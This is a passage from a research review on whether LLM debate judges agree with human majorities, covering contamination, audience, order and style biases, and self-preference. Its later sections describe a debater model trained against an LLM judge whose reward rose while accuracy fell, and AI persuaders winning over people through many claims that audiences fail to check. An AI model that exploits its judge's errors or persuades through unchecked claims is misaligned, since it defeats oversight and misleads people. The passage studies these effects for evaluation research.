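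Another risk is that a test on these debates measures the model's memory. According to *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), the debate.org data run from October 2007 to September 2018, before any of these models existed. Developers train most large models on text from the public web, much of it from Common Crawl, which *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes as the largest free collection of web pages. A model's training data may therefore include the debates and, more seriously, the votes.

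Rescala and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had memorized the debates by giving it excerpts from 100 of them, and it did not reproduce any in full. They acknowledge that the model could still have learned who won without being able to reproduce the text. They also told GPT-4 in the prompt that it had no knowledge of anything after the date of the debate, but the instruction doesn't erase what the model has learned.

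The ceiling can also help detect whether a model saw the votes during training. A judge that knows only the arguments can't predict who happened to vote, so it should agree with a five-person panel on a 55–45 debate no more than about 59% of the time. A model that matched such panels 80% of the time over hundreds of close debates would probably have seen the votes. This check requires a separate estimate of how the audience splits, such as from a new panel. GPT-4's 86.2% does not look suspicious, because the ceiling on debates with clear margins is probably above 90%. But a model could have seen the votes and still score below the ceiling, so debates held after the model's training ended are a safer test.

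## Which audience is asked, and which question

A ceiling on agreement applies to one audience answering one question. The majority may favor the other side if the same people answer a slightly different question, or if other people answer the same one. A model can therefore agree with one majority and disagree with another about the same debate.

### Four questions about the same debate

Researchers who want to know who won a debate have asked people at least four different things:

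- Who argued better?
- Which side do you agree with?
- Did the debate change your mind?
- How good was each speech?

Here are ten invented readers of the debate about car bans, grouped by their answers. They marked each side's speeches from 1 to 5.

| Readers | View before | View after | Who argued better | Mark for proposition | Mark for opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | For the ban | For | Proposition | 4 | 3 |
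| 2 | Against | For | Proposition | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Against | Against | Proposition | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Against | Against | Opposition | 1 | 5 |

Seven of the ten readers think the proposition argued better, so it wins on that question. Six still oppose the ban after reading, so the opposition wins if the question is which side they agree with. The proposition wins if the question is which side changed more minds, because it gained two supporters and lost none. The opposition wins on average marks, 3.6 to 3.1, because three readers marked the proposition so low that they outweighed the seven who gave it the higher mark. A model that names the proposition as the winner therefore matches this audience on two of the four questions.

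Debate organisers disagree about whether the team with more speaker points must win. The English-Speaking Union (2023) tells judges of school debates that the team with fewer points sometimes wins, which is called a "low-point win". The NCFCA, an American debate league, uses points for separate awards and to break ties between teams with equal records (*Assigning Speaker Points*, 2025). A World Schools ballot from the NSDA, another American organisation, does not allow low-point wins. An LLM judge that scores both sides and names the higher scorer as the winner follows the NSDA's convention, and will sometimes be wrong under the other two.

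The existing evidence on LLM judges mixes answers to these questions. Sternlicht and colleagues' raters scored single speeches, voters on debate.org said who had made the more convincing arguments, and Reddit posters reported whether they had changed their minds. If an LLM agrees with people on one of these questions, that is only indirect evidence about whether it would agree with them on the others.

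### Naming a winner and changing one's mind

Researchers have to put several of the questions to the same people to see how the answers relate. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg et al., 2026) did this with 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, debated 20 experienced human debaters over six turns. All the judges were people, five for each anonymised debate. They named a winner, scored 11 qualities from 0 to 100, and gave their own position on the motion before and after the debate.

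Llama's win rate was 51.2%, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. A percentage of 100 debates would be a whole number, so the 51.2% is presumably 256 of the 500 individual verdicts. The number of debates Llama won by majority can't be worked out from that figure. With 256 votes, it could have won 60 debates, each by three votes to two, or only 40. A researcher who used these debates to test an LLM judge would have to look up the majority in each one.

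The raters' own positions tended to shift towards the side they had named as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued it, so verdicts carry some information about persuasion. Good arguments may both win debates and change minds, or readers may call a side the winner because they are starting to agree with it. A before-and-after comparison in the same people can't separate these two explanations.

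Even a reliable link of this kind would not make the questions interchangeable. The invented readers show the same tendency, since two of the seven who named the proposition moved towards it and nobody moved away from the side they had named. Most of them still ended up against the ban. A model that predicts who argued better might therefore predict fairly well which way opinion moves but poorly where it ends up.

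Llama generally scored higher than people on qualities of presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most qualities of substance, including evidence and originality. Raters told to reward clear presentation would presumably have given it more wins than raters told to consider only the evidence.

AI has a clearer lead in experiments that measure persuasion alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, including world championship debaters. The formats of debates and these experiments differ too much to show that winning debates and changing minds are separate skills. In the experiments, the AI talked directly with the people it was trying to persuade, and its advantage came from supplying more information quickly. After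 coaching, human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length.

### Website voters and tournament judges

Most human verdicts on full debates come from website members who choose to vote, from readers whom researchers recruit, or from trained adjudicators. The websites provide the largest collections. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) describes a set of 78,000 debates from debate.org, where voters could state their politics, religion and position on issues such as abortion. These voters chose which debates to vote on, so a debate on abortion may have attracted mainly people with strong views about it.

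DebateArt, a similar website, has stricter rules. Its voters choose a winner separately for arguments, sources, legibility and conduct, and must explain their choices. Moderators supervise the votes. In *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) collected 100 DebateArt debates for PanelBench, a benchmark for automatic debate judges. They merged legibility and conduct into a single "language" category and gave arguments a weight of 3, and sources and language a weight of 2 each.

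| What the voters judged | Pro won | Tie | Con won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 33 | 11 | 56 |
| Sources | 14 | 67 | 19 |
| Language | 9 | 66 | 25 |
| Overall (weighted) | 37 | 7 | 56 |

With these weights, a debater who wins on arguments but loses on sources and language loses the debate by four points to three. This is probably uncommon, because about two thirds of the debates were tied on sources and a similar share on language, so the vote on arguments usually determined the winner. Still, winning the debate overall is different from arguing better, and researchers can use either measure with PanelBench. Some panels are also very small. In a debate on whether God's existence is impossible, one side won on arguments by two votes to none, and in another about the Christian God the vote was three to two.

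PanelBench also includes 22 debates from the knockout rounds of the World Universities Debating Championship and two other major tournaments. Each debate has four teams, two on each side of the motion, and every team competes against the other three. The official verdicts name the winning teams, with no ties and no separate results for sources or language. Two teams won in 16 of the debates, and Liang and colleagues counted either as a correct answer.

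The Debatrix paper tested the January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-4-0125-preview). It also tested its own system, Debatrix, in which GPT-3.5 analyses one speech at a time, considers each quality separately and then combines the results. For DebateArt, the paper reported an error score in which naming the wrong side counts as 1 and confusing a tie with a win counts as 0.5. The score is the square root of the average squared error, so lower is better. The last three rows are calculated from the published totals.

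| Judge | Error on DebateArt | Tournament debates correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51 | 0% (most were too long for it) |
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 35% |
| Debatrix | 0.42 | 52% |
| Always answering "tie" | 0.48 | not applicable |
| Picking a team at random | not applicable | 43% |
| Always picking the Opening Opposition | not applicable | 73% |

The results are weak for both audiences. On DebateArt, GPT-4 did barely better than a program that always answers "tie". On the tournament debates, GPT-4 did worse than chance and Debatrix did a little better than chance. Neither came close to the 73% accuracy of always picking the Opening Opposition, the second team to speak, which happened to win 16 of the 22 debates.

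DebateArt's members and the tournament judges judged different debates, so the effect of the audience can't be separated from the effect of the material, and it would be wrong to conclude that models match website voters better than they match professionals. The world tournament debates were more than three times as long as those on DebateArt. GPT-4 also picked one of the two teams that spoke in the second half every time, which looks like an order effect and would have lowered its agreement with any audience. It did better on 25 debates from a Catalan tournament where the side that spoke first also spoke last, with an F1 of 0.63 to 0.66.

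Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, came closer to a fair comparison by having a model and trained adjudicators judge the same 200 debates on Chinese motions. The model was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, running Debatrix. The three adjudicators each had three to five years of experience in Chinese competitive debating and had coached university teams. They knew only that both sides had an equal burden of proof. Each voted for a win, a loss or a tie, and the majority decided, though three judges with three options can split evenly and produce no majority. Zhang and colleagues used the two sets of verdicts to build two separate rankings of the debaters, which are weak evidence of agreement on single debates.

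Adjudicators may also follow instructions that ordinary readers never receive. NCFCA (2025) tells its judges to compare the teams' reasoning, arguments, clarity, supporting sources and conduct. If a model gets these instructions and the public doesn't, part of any disagreement between them comes from the instructions.

### How far experts agree with each other

An expert panel is useful as a standard only if the experts broadly agree, and on close questions they may not. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each, so competent lawyers could reasonably disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 wrote arguments for both sides. Some of these models, along with others, then read opposing arguments and decided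 the cases.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments and chose which argument in each pair would be more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.116. Pairs of ordinary participants in the plastics study also agreed 56% of the time, though on a different task. Legal training evidently didn't lead the two graduates to agree reliably here.

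| Author of the argument | Preferred by first graduate | Preferred by second graduate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 48% |

Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. Suttle and Lillis infer that the models respond to some features of arguments that the graduates did not consider important.

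That may be right, but the evidence is limited. Each author appeared in only 90 comparisons, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points, and both graduates could easily consider GPT-4o the weakest. The tasks also differed, because the graduates predicted which of two arguments for the same side would persuade someone else, while the models decided which side should win the case. As Suttle and Lillis point out, a judge in court has to settle the legal question itself, whereas a debate judge compares the arguments.

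This difference matters because a model may favor one side before it reads any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer in at least 95% of trials when given only the facts and the legal question. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its initial answer in 7% to 11% of trials when it saw only an argument against that answer, while the smaller Qwen3-32B changed its answer in 81% to 93%. Researchers who ask a model like Gemini which side is right may therefore learn very little about the debate.

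### What voters believed beforehand

People also bring opinions to a debate, and these can change the majority even if nobody changes their assessment of the arguments. Suppose 40% of voters always back the side they already favoured. The other 60% go by the arguments and split 65 to 35 for the proposition. If the committed voters are evenly divided, the proposition's vote share is

0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 59%

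If four in five of the committed voters favour the opposition, it is

0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 47%

The proposition now loses the same debate. A model that judged only the arguments, and reached the same verdict on them as the uncommitted voters, would agree with the first audience but not the second. This is a particular problem with website votes, because the people who choose to vote on a topic may be the ones who have already taken a side.

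Prior beliefs probably do have such effects. Earlier studies reviewed in *The Moral Debater* (2022) found that religion and political background affect which arguments people find persuasive, and that information about people's beliefs and personality makes persuasion easier to predict. A model given only the transcript has none of this information.

Asking about changes of mind doesn't remove the problem. In an experiment in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), crowdworkers answered questions such as whether the death penalty should be allowed, read some arguments and answered again. Those who began neutral changed their views more than the others. An audience with many undecided people will therefore tend to shift further than one with few, even if both think the same side argued better. The side that starts ahead also has fewer people left to win over. In the invented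 car debate, the opposition began with eight of the ten readers, so it could have gained only two more.

One remedy is to record people's opinions before the debate and report the verdicts separately for supporters, opponents and the undecided. If supporters and opponents of the car ban name the same winner, the result should hold for audiences with a different mix of opinions. If each group names its own side, the majority verdict depends mainly on how many supporters and opponents were in the audience.

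### Whether a persona can represent an audience

Recruiting a particular audience is expensive, so some researchers describe one for a model to play instead. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, plays 20 people with different biographies, who each choose between two messages. Another version of the experiments uses demographic profiles instead of biographies. Similar results from the two versions would show that the findings don't depend on how the personas are written, but the same model plays both audiences.

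Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared personas with the people they were meant to represent. They had 23 open models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, rate how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were. The human ratings came from 971 people of known gender, age, race and education. For each group, Occhipinti and colleagues compared the whole spread of ratings, because two groups can have the same average even if members of one agree and members of the other are divided.

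Without a persona, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between White and Black raters was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a modest gap, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step on the five-point scale. Adding a persona moved the models' ratings, especially on offensiveness, towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, where improvement was most needed. These effects nearly cancelled out when averaged over all groups, so the average alone would have made personas look harmless.

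One of the texts was a Reddit comment attacking men who tell women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When the prompt included a woman's profile, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four raters are too few to prove anything, but the example shows how a persona can make a divided group look uniform. In a debate, a model that did this could still pick the winner correctly if its answer matched the majority's, but its estimate of the vote share would be wrong.

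Giving the model more information about each person helps only partly. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 groups of four people discussing topics such as euthanasia, along with each person's private opinion before and after. They then had seven models play these people, given each person's demographic details, initial opinions and reasons. The simulated groups converged on a shared opinion much more than the real ones did. Training three small models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on the human conversations reduced this convergence, but the simulated opinions still changed differently from the real ones. The discussions had no winner, so this discouraging result bears mainly on whether a simulated audience can report changes of mind.

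Neither study tested debate verdicts. Rahman and colleagues did, using the COVID-19 debates, and found that personas made GPT-4o more accurate but no closer to the people it was imitating. A persona may work for some audiences and questions, but researchers would have to check it against real members of each audience, which removes much of the saving from using a model instead of people.

### Nine measures of persuasion

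Different automatic measures of persuasion should rank models in a similar order if the choice of question matters little. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (October 2026) tested this in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* by applying nine published measures to the same 15 models, from Mistral-7B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some measures had an LLM judge score an argument. Others recorded whether a simulated listener changed its stated opinion, accepted a false claim or gave money. GPT-4o was the judge and GPT-4.1-mini the listener wherever a measure needed one.

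The rankings had little in common. Seven different models came first on at least one measure, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Among the eight measures that gave stable results, the mean correlation was 0.25. Correcting for random noise raised it only to 0.29. Among the five most capable models, the mean was 0.00.

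This is partly because some models refused the manipulation tasks and so scored zero on them. Leaving out the refusals raised the mean correlation to 0.34. The five measures of open, rational persuasion also agreed fairly well with each other (0.56), while the three that involved manipulation did not (0.03). Measures of the same kind of outcome, such as a change of belief, agreed no better than measures of different kinds. So the task seems to have mattered more than the type of score, although eight measures are too few to be sure.

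These rankings compare models as persuaders, so a low correlation between them doesn't show that any LLM judge is wrong about debates. How well such measures match people is more relevant here. Dementaviciute and colleagues, drawing on *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a review of 30 automated methods, note that only some methods have been checked against human judgments. Among those, agreement is strong for methods that score arguments and mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. In their own check, GPT-4o matched 77% of 211 human verdicts on which of two written justifications was more persuasive (kappa 0.62), which fits the result for methods that score arguments.

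This pattern is plausible because a model needs only the texts to judge which is more persuasive, but it also needs information about people's initial views to predict whether they will change their minds. Evidence that a model can score arguments therefore shouldn't be used to support claims about what an audience will come to believe.

### What a claim about the majority has to specify

The claim that a model agrees with the majority has no definite meaning until we know the exact question people answered and whether the model answered the same one. It also depends on who the people were, how they came to take part, and what they thought of the motion beforehand. Finally, it depends on the number of people per debate and the rule used to pick a winner from their answers, including how ties and narrow votes were handled.

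Liu, Liu and He found 86.2% agreement between GPT-4 and voters on debate.org. That figure applies to the November 2023 version of the model, to self-selected voters who said which side was more convincing, and to debates with a clear winner. It is therefore weak evidence about close debates, trained adjudicators or changes of mind.

The right audience to compare a model with depends on how its verdict will be used. A tournament that wants help with judging needs a model that matches its adjudicators, and a campaign that wants to know how voters will react needs one that matches those voters, including their prejudices. A model could match one group well and the other badly.

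## Whether agreement survives changes in order, style and debater

Suppose a model matches the majority of a chosen audience, on a chosen question, in most of several hundred debates. The agreement rate might still change if the same arguments came in another order or format, or from stronger debaters.

Presentation influences people too, so a model can agree with them by reacting to it in the same way. If a judge names the majority's winner in 60 of 100 debates and picks the last speaker in the other 40, its agreement rate depends on how often the majority favours the last speaker in those 40.

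| Majority favours the last speaker in | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| 70% of the 40 debates | 60 + 28 = 88% |
| 50% of them | 60 + 20 = 80% |
| 30% of them | 60 + 12 = 72% |

The judge has the same bias in every row. Its agreement rate with people is higher when they share that bias and lower when they have the opposite one.

### The last speaker and the second option

In 2024, Liu, Liu and He tested order effects on debates from debate.org. They balanced 1,300 debates so that each side spoke last equally often and won the vote equally often. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side the prompt listed second. It also named the opposition the winner more often when that side was labelled B rather than A, or −1 rather than 1.

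GPT-3.5 also favoured the last speaker. With the labels A and B, it picked the last speaker in 816 of 1,284 verdicts (64%), although voters had chosen that speaker in only half of these debates. GPT-4 had similar preferences. When the researchers asked for the loser instead of the winner, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 82% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

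Across the site, voters picked the last speaker about two thirds of the time. Scepticism about the motion may explain some of this, because the opposition often spoke last. But the opposition won only about 60% of debates, so speaking last probably helped in itself. A model's preference for the last speaker could therefore have raised its agreement with these voters, whether or not the last speaker had argued better.

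Newer models vary a great deal in how much order affects their choices. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each judge's rate of picking the first-listed chatbot answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) instead counted how often a judge picked the same position, and so a different summary, after two summaries swapped places. With no ties allowed, this happened on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

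The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same judge. A judge that tossed a coin would pick the first answer half the time, so its gap would be zero, but its choice would flip on half of all pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's tiny gap therefore doesn't prove that order never affects its verdicts.

A model's order effect also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on chatbot answers. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, swapping the order changed its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on just one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much closer to neutral, favoring the second position on 68 pairs and the first on 38.

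Changing the order probably affects verdicts most in evenly matched debates. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 mini, on school reading texts and student essays, and found order effects mostly on close pairs. The models that kept their verdicts after a swap were not reliably the ones that matched human rankings.

Some tests miss order effects because they are too easy. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of identical answers, allowed ties, and concluded that order effects had become negligible. But in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that called every identical pair a tie still showed order effects when one of the two texts displayed citations. This matters for debates, where the two sides are never identical and often only one cites sources.

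Soumik's other results suggest that order still mattered. When he asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a verdict in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed, its agreement with human labels rose by 4.7 points. Part of that gain may have come from adding ties, since the human labels also included ties.

These studies all changed the order in which the prompt listed two separate texts. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of speaking order, because it had models rank the arguments within a debate. The models' performance varied with where an argument appeared and was worse on long arguments. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step reduced both problems. But the study scored the models against a formula that ranks arguments by how other arguments attack and support them, so the result doesn't show whether people would have had the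 same difficulties.

### Whether people favour the first speaker

In the detective debates of October 2026, people seemed to favor the side that spoke first, the opposite of debate.org's voters. Liu and colleagues found that 63% of readers named the culprit when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, compared with 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without added rhetoric, the figures were 75% and 32%.

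The debater who accused the culprit always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so this difference might come from the stories rather than the speaking order. If order made no difference and some stories were easier than others, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two easiest were the two where that debater spoke first, because there are six ways to choose two stories out of four. The reported p-value, below 0.001, doesn't account for this.

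The six models' verdicts on the same debates help a little because they allow a comparison within each story. This table shows the accuracy figures for people and models, recalculated as the share who chose the first speaker.

| Story | First speaker accused | People who chose the first speaker | Model verdicts for the first speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarterback | The culprit | 72% | 51% |
| A necklace | The culprit | 66% | 34% |
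| A trophy | An innocent suspect | 49% | 29% |
| A briefcase | An innocent suspect | 71% | 44% |

People chose the first speaker more often than the models did in all four stories, by 20 to 32 points. The gap stayed in the same direction even when the first speaker accused an innocent suspect. It should have reversed if one group were simply better at finding the culprit, so people and models seem to react differently to speaking order. The comparison can't show whether people favour the first speaker, models favour the second, or both. With only four stories, all the gaps would also be in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

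Speaker order may have only a modest effect on agreement. Overall, the 369 readers chose the first speaker 61% of the time, and the models did so about 40% of the time. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, a person and a model would agree 0.61 × 0.40 + 0.39 × 0.60 = 48% of the time. If the models had also chosen the first speaker 61% of the time, agreement would be 52%.

The direction of an order bias matters more than its size, because a judge that favours the last speaker would agree more often with debate.org's voters but less often with these readers. Researchers therefore can't assume that a judge's bias will have the same effect with a new audience.

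### Longer and more formatted arguments

Soumik also tested style with pairs of answers that had the same content, which a fair judge would call ties. In 50 pairs, one answer used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other was plain prose. In another 50, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other answer.

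| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five models preferred it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o preferred it on 53%. With only 60 human judgments, the human rate could easily be 12 points higher or lower, but even the higher rate wouldn't be near 97%.

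A strong preference for markdown would raise agreement on these pairs. People leaned slightly towards markdown, so a judge that always chose it would agree with them 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge that ignored formatting. But the same preference could lower agreement when the plainer side has the better argument. A person who slightly prefers markdown will usually still pick the better argument, while a judge with a strong preference may not. A test made up mostly of evenly matched debates could therefore fail to reveal that a judge exaggerates a bias people share.

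People and at least some models more clearly share a preference for length. Longer replies did better with both posters and models in the Reddit study, and longer speeches had the largest estimated effect on people in the detective debates. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer in Soumik's test, so it might be less open to padding than Gemini 2.5 Pro and still agree less often with people. It didn't dislike length in general, since all five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the other was shorter only because Soumik had cut it off.

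*Auditing the Judge*, by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for preferences in LLM judges that people don't share. It first looks for features that could explain why model and human judgments conflict. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), this step used 1,830 cases in which the model had contradicted a unanimous human judgment. The paper then takes cases where model and human judgments agree, rewrites an answer to add one of those features, and checks whether the model's verdict changes.

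GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reversed its verdict in 39.4% of cases after an answer was rewritten as a comprehensive list, and in 36.6% after a change of length. Across the judges tested, the average reversal rate was 28.6% for lists, 15.4% for a professional tone and 8.3% for technical jargon. A reversal doesn't necessarily mean that a judge disagrees with people, because readers might also prefer the new list. Researchers would need human verdicts on the rewritten answers to find out.

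Models and humans can differ in their preferences about content as well as style. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compared three models with human annotators on more than 27,000 pairs of answers. The models valued detail and formality in academic advice more than the annotators did, and were less favourable to legal advice that recommended active steps such as calling the police or filing a lawsuit. If these preferences carried over to debates, which nobody appears to have tested, a model would tend to underrate a debater who speaks informally and calls for drastic action.

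### Judges that prefer their own writing

When one of the debaters is a language model, the judge may be the same model or a closely related one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether 20 models preferred their own answers to 100 ordinary questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. A model might choose its own answer because that answer is better rather than out of bias, so they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of ten and kept only pairs whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point.

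Each model compared its own answer with another model's twice, once in each order. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when two other models had written the pair.

| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
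| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. More capable models were not reliably fairer, so choosing a stronger judge isn't enough to avoid this bias. Among strongly biased models, asking for a separate choice on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

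Subtracting the baseline can't completely remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it removes them. In the baseline, each of the other models' answers takes a turn as the chosen one, so any preference for long answers averages out. But it doesn't average out if the judge's own answer is always the longer of the pair. LongCat may recognise its own writing, or it may just prefer that style.

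For agreement with people, why a judge prefers an answer matters less than whether people prefer it too. Three human experts helped to check which answers were equally good, but there are no human votes between equally good answers. If people also liked LongCat's style, its apparent self-preference would raise its agreement with them.

A model's bias toward its own writing can't favour either side when it writes both, as in the COVID-19 debates, where GPT-4o argued both sides and judged the result. The bias matters most when a model judges a debate between itself and a person or a rival model. An agreement rate from debates between people gives no information about that case.

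The baselines also give some evidence about whether order affects verdicts. Only one answer in a pair can win in both orders, so a judge that never changed its verdict would have a baseline of 50%. Kimi-K2-Thinking had a baseline of 10.8%, which implies that it chose the same answer in both orders on only about 22% of the pairs. On the rest, it either changed its choice or gave no usable verdict.

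### Debaters that are more persuasive than people

The older collections of debates contain little writing by strong AI systems. LLM judges will increasingly meet arguments of a different kind.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of people. One group was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader had a text conversation with one person about a British policy question, and that person rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

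The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. A conversation with the AI contained about 37 checkable claims. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with coached debaters.

The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

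This could make LLM judges disagree with people, because a judge that marked down the false claims would differ from an audience that believed them. But if the judge rewarded the number of claims, it might agree closely with the audience and also be wrong. Agreement measured on debates with few claims on each side can't show which of these would happen.

The result may not fully carry over to judged debates, because it comes from conversations. Debates usually limit the length of speeches, which would remove much of AI's advantage. In Belluzzo and colleagues' debates, Llama 3.1 405B won only about half of the individual verdicts against experienced human debaters, though it is an older model. It still seems fairly safe to expect that new debates will contain more information, and more claims to check, than the debates used to measure most of the agreement rates.

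### Debaters trained to win the judge's verdict

A debater that learns from an LLM judge's verdicts is a harder test than a merely persuasive one, because it adapts to that particular judge. Kenton and colleagues studied this kind of training in August 2026. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which stayed the same throughout.

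The model being trained wrote a solution as the solver and argued against it as the critic. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The comparison condition had no critic, so the judge saw only the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

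Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers less and less. With a critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer and the solver kept most of what it had learned.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
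| Reward based on the correct answer | 77.3% |

Peak accuracy rose by only about two points, or 45% of the gap to training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues rightly put more weight on the stability, because without the correct answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. In a version with an even weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critique helped further.

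Debate offers only partial protection, because this kind of training can reward either debater for exploiting the judge's errors instead of arguing well. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words to keep the two roles balanced, but acknowledge that this leaves a critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. They also tested only mathematics, and expect judges to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from plausible argument on questions without a checkable answer.

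The experiment shows that a judge's reliability can change even when the model doesn't, though it doesn't measure agreement with a majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the same model throughout training, but it became less accurate because the solutions it read changed.

Agreement with people can fall in the same way. Suppose a judge matches the majority in 92% of ordinary debates but in only 20% of debates where one side uses a certain style of argument. If that style appears in 5% of debates, the judge's overall agreement rate is

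0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 88%

Now suppose debaters train against this judge, discover that the style wins, and use it in 60% of debates:

0.40 × 0.92 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 49%

The 88% was an average over the original mix of debates. Training changed that mix, but not the judge or the audience. A test on the original debates would have contained too few examples of the style for the judge's weakness to affect the result much.

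If the style had influenced people as much as it influenced the judge, the agreement rate would have stayed high. Either way, the judge's verdicts alone would not reveal the style's effect, because they don't distinguish a debater that has learned to argue better from one that has only learned to win.

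## How to design a test of alignment with the majority

An LLM judge can agree with human majorities on one set of debates and disagree with them on the next, especially once debaters train against it. A convincing test therefore needs new debates and new votes, and researchers have to make most of the important decisions before anyone votes.

### Collecting the debates and the votes

Researchers should first write down whose majority they mean and the exact question they will ask. "British adults, asked who argued better" is specific enough, unlike "human preference". The model should get the same question as the human readers, word for word, with any definitions they receive. Readers should also state their opinion of the motion before reading the debate, so that researchers can later compare supporters with opponents.

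The debates should be new, so that no model can have seen the votes in training. Researchers should choose the motions in advance and keep every debate, however close the vote. They also need to set the rules before the votes come in for excluding inattentive readers or unfinished debates, because it is tempting to exclude awkward cases afterwards.

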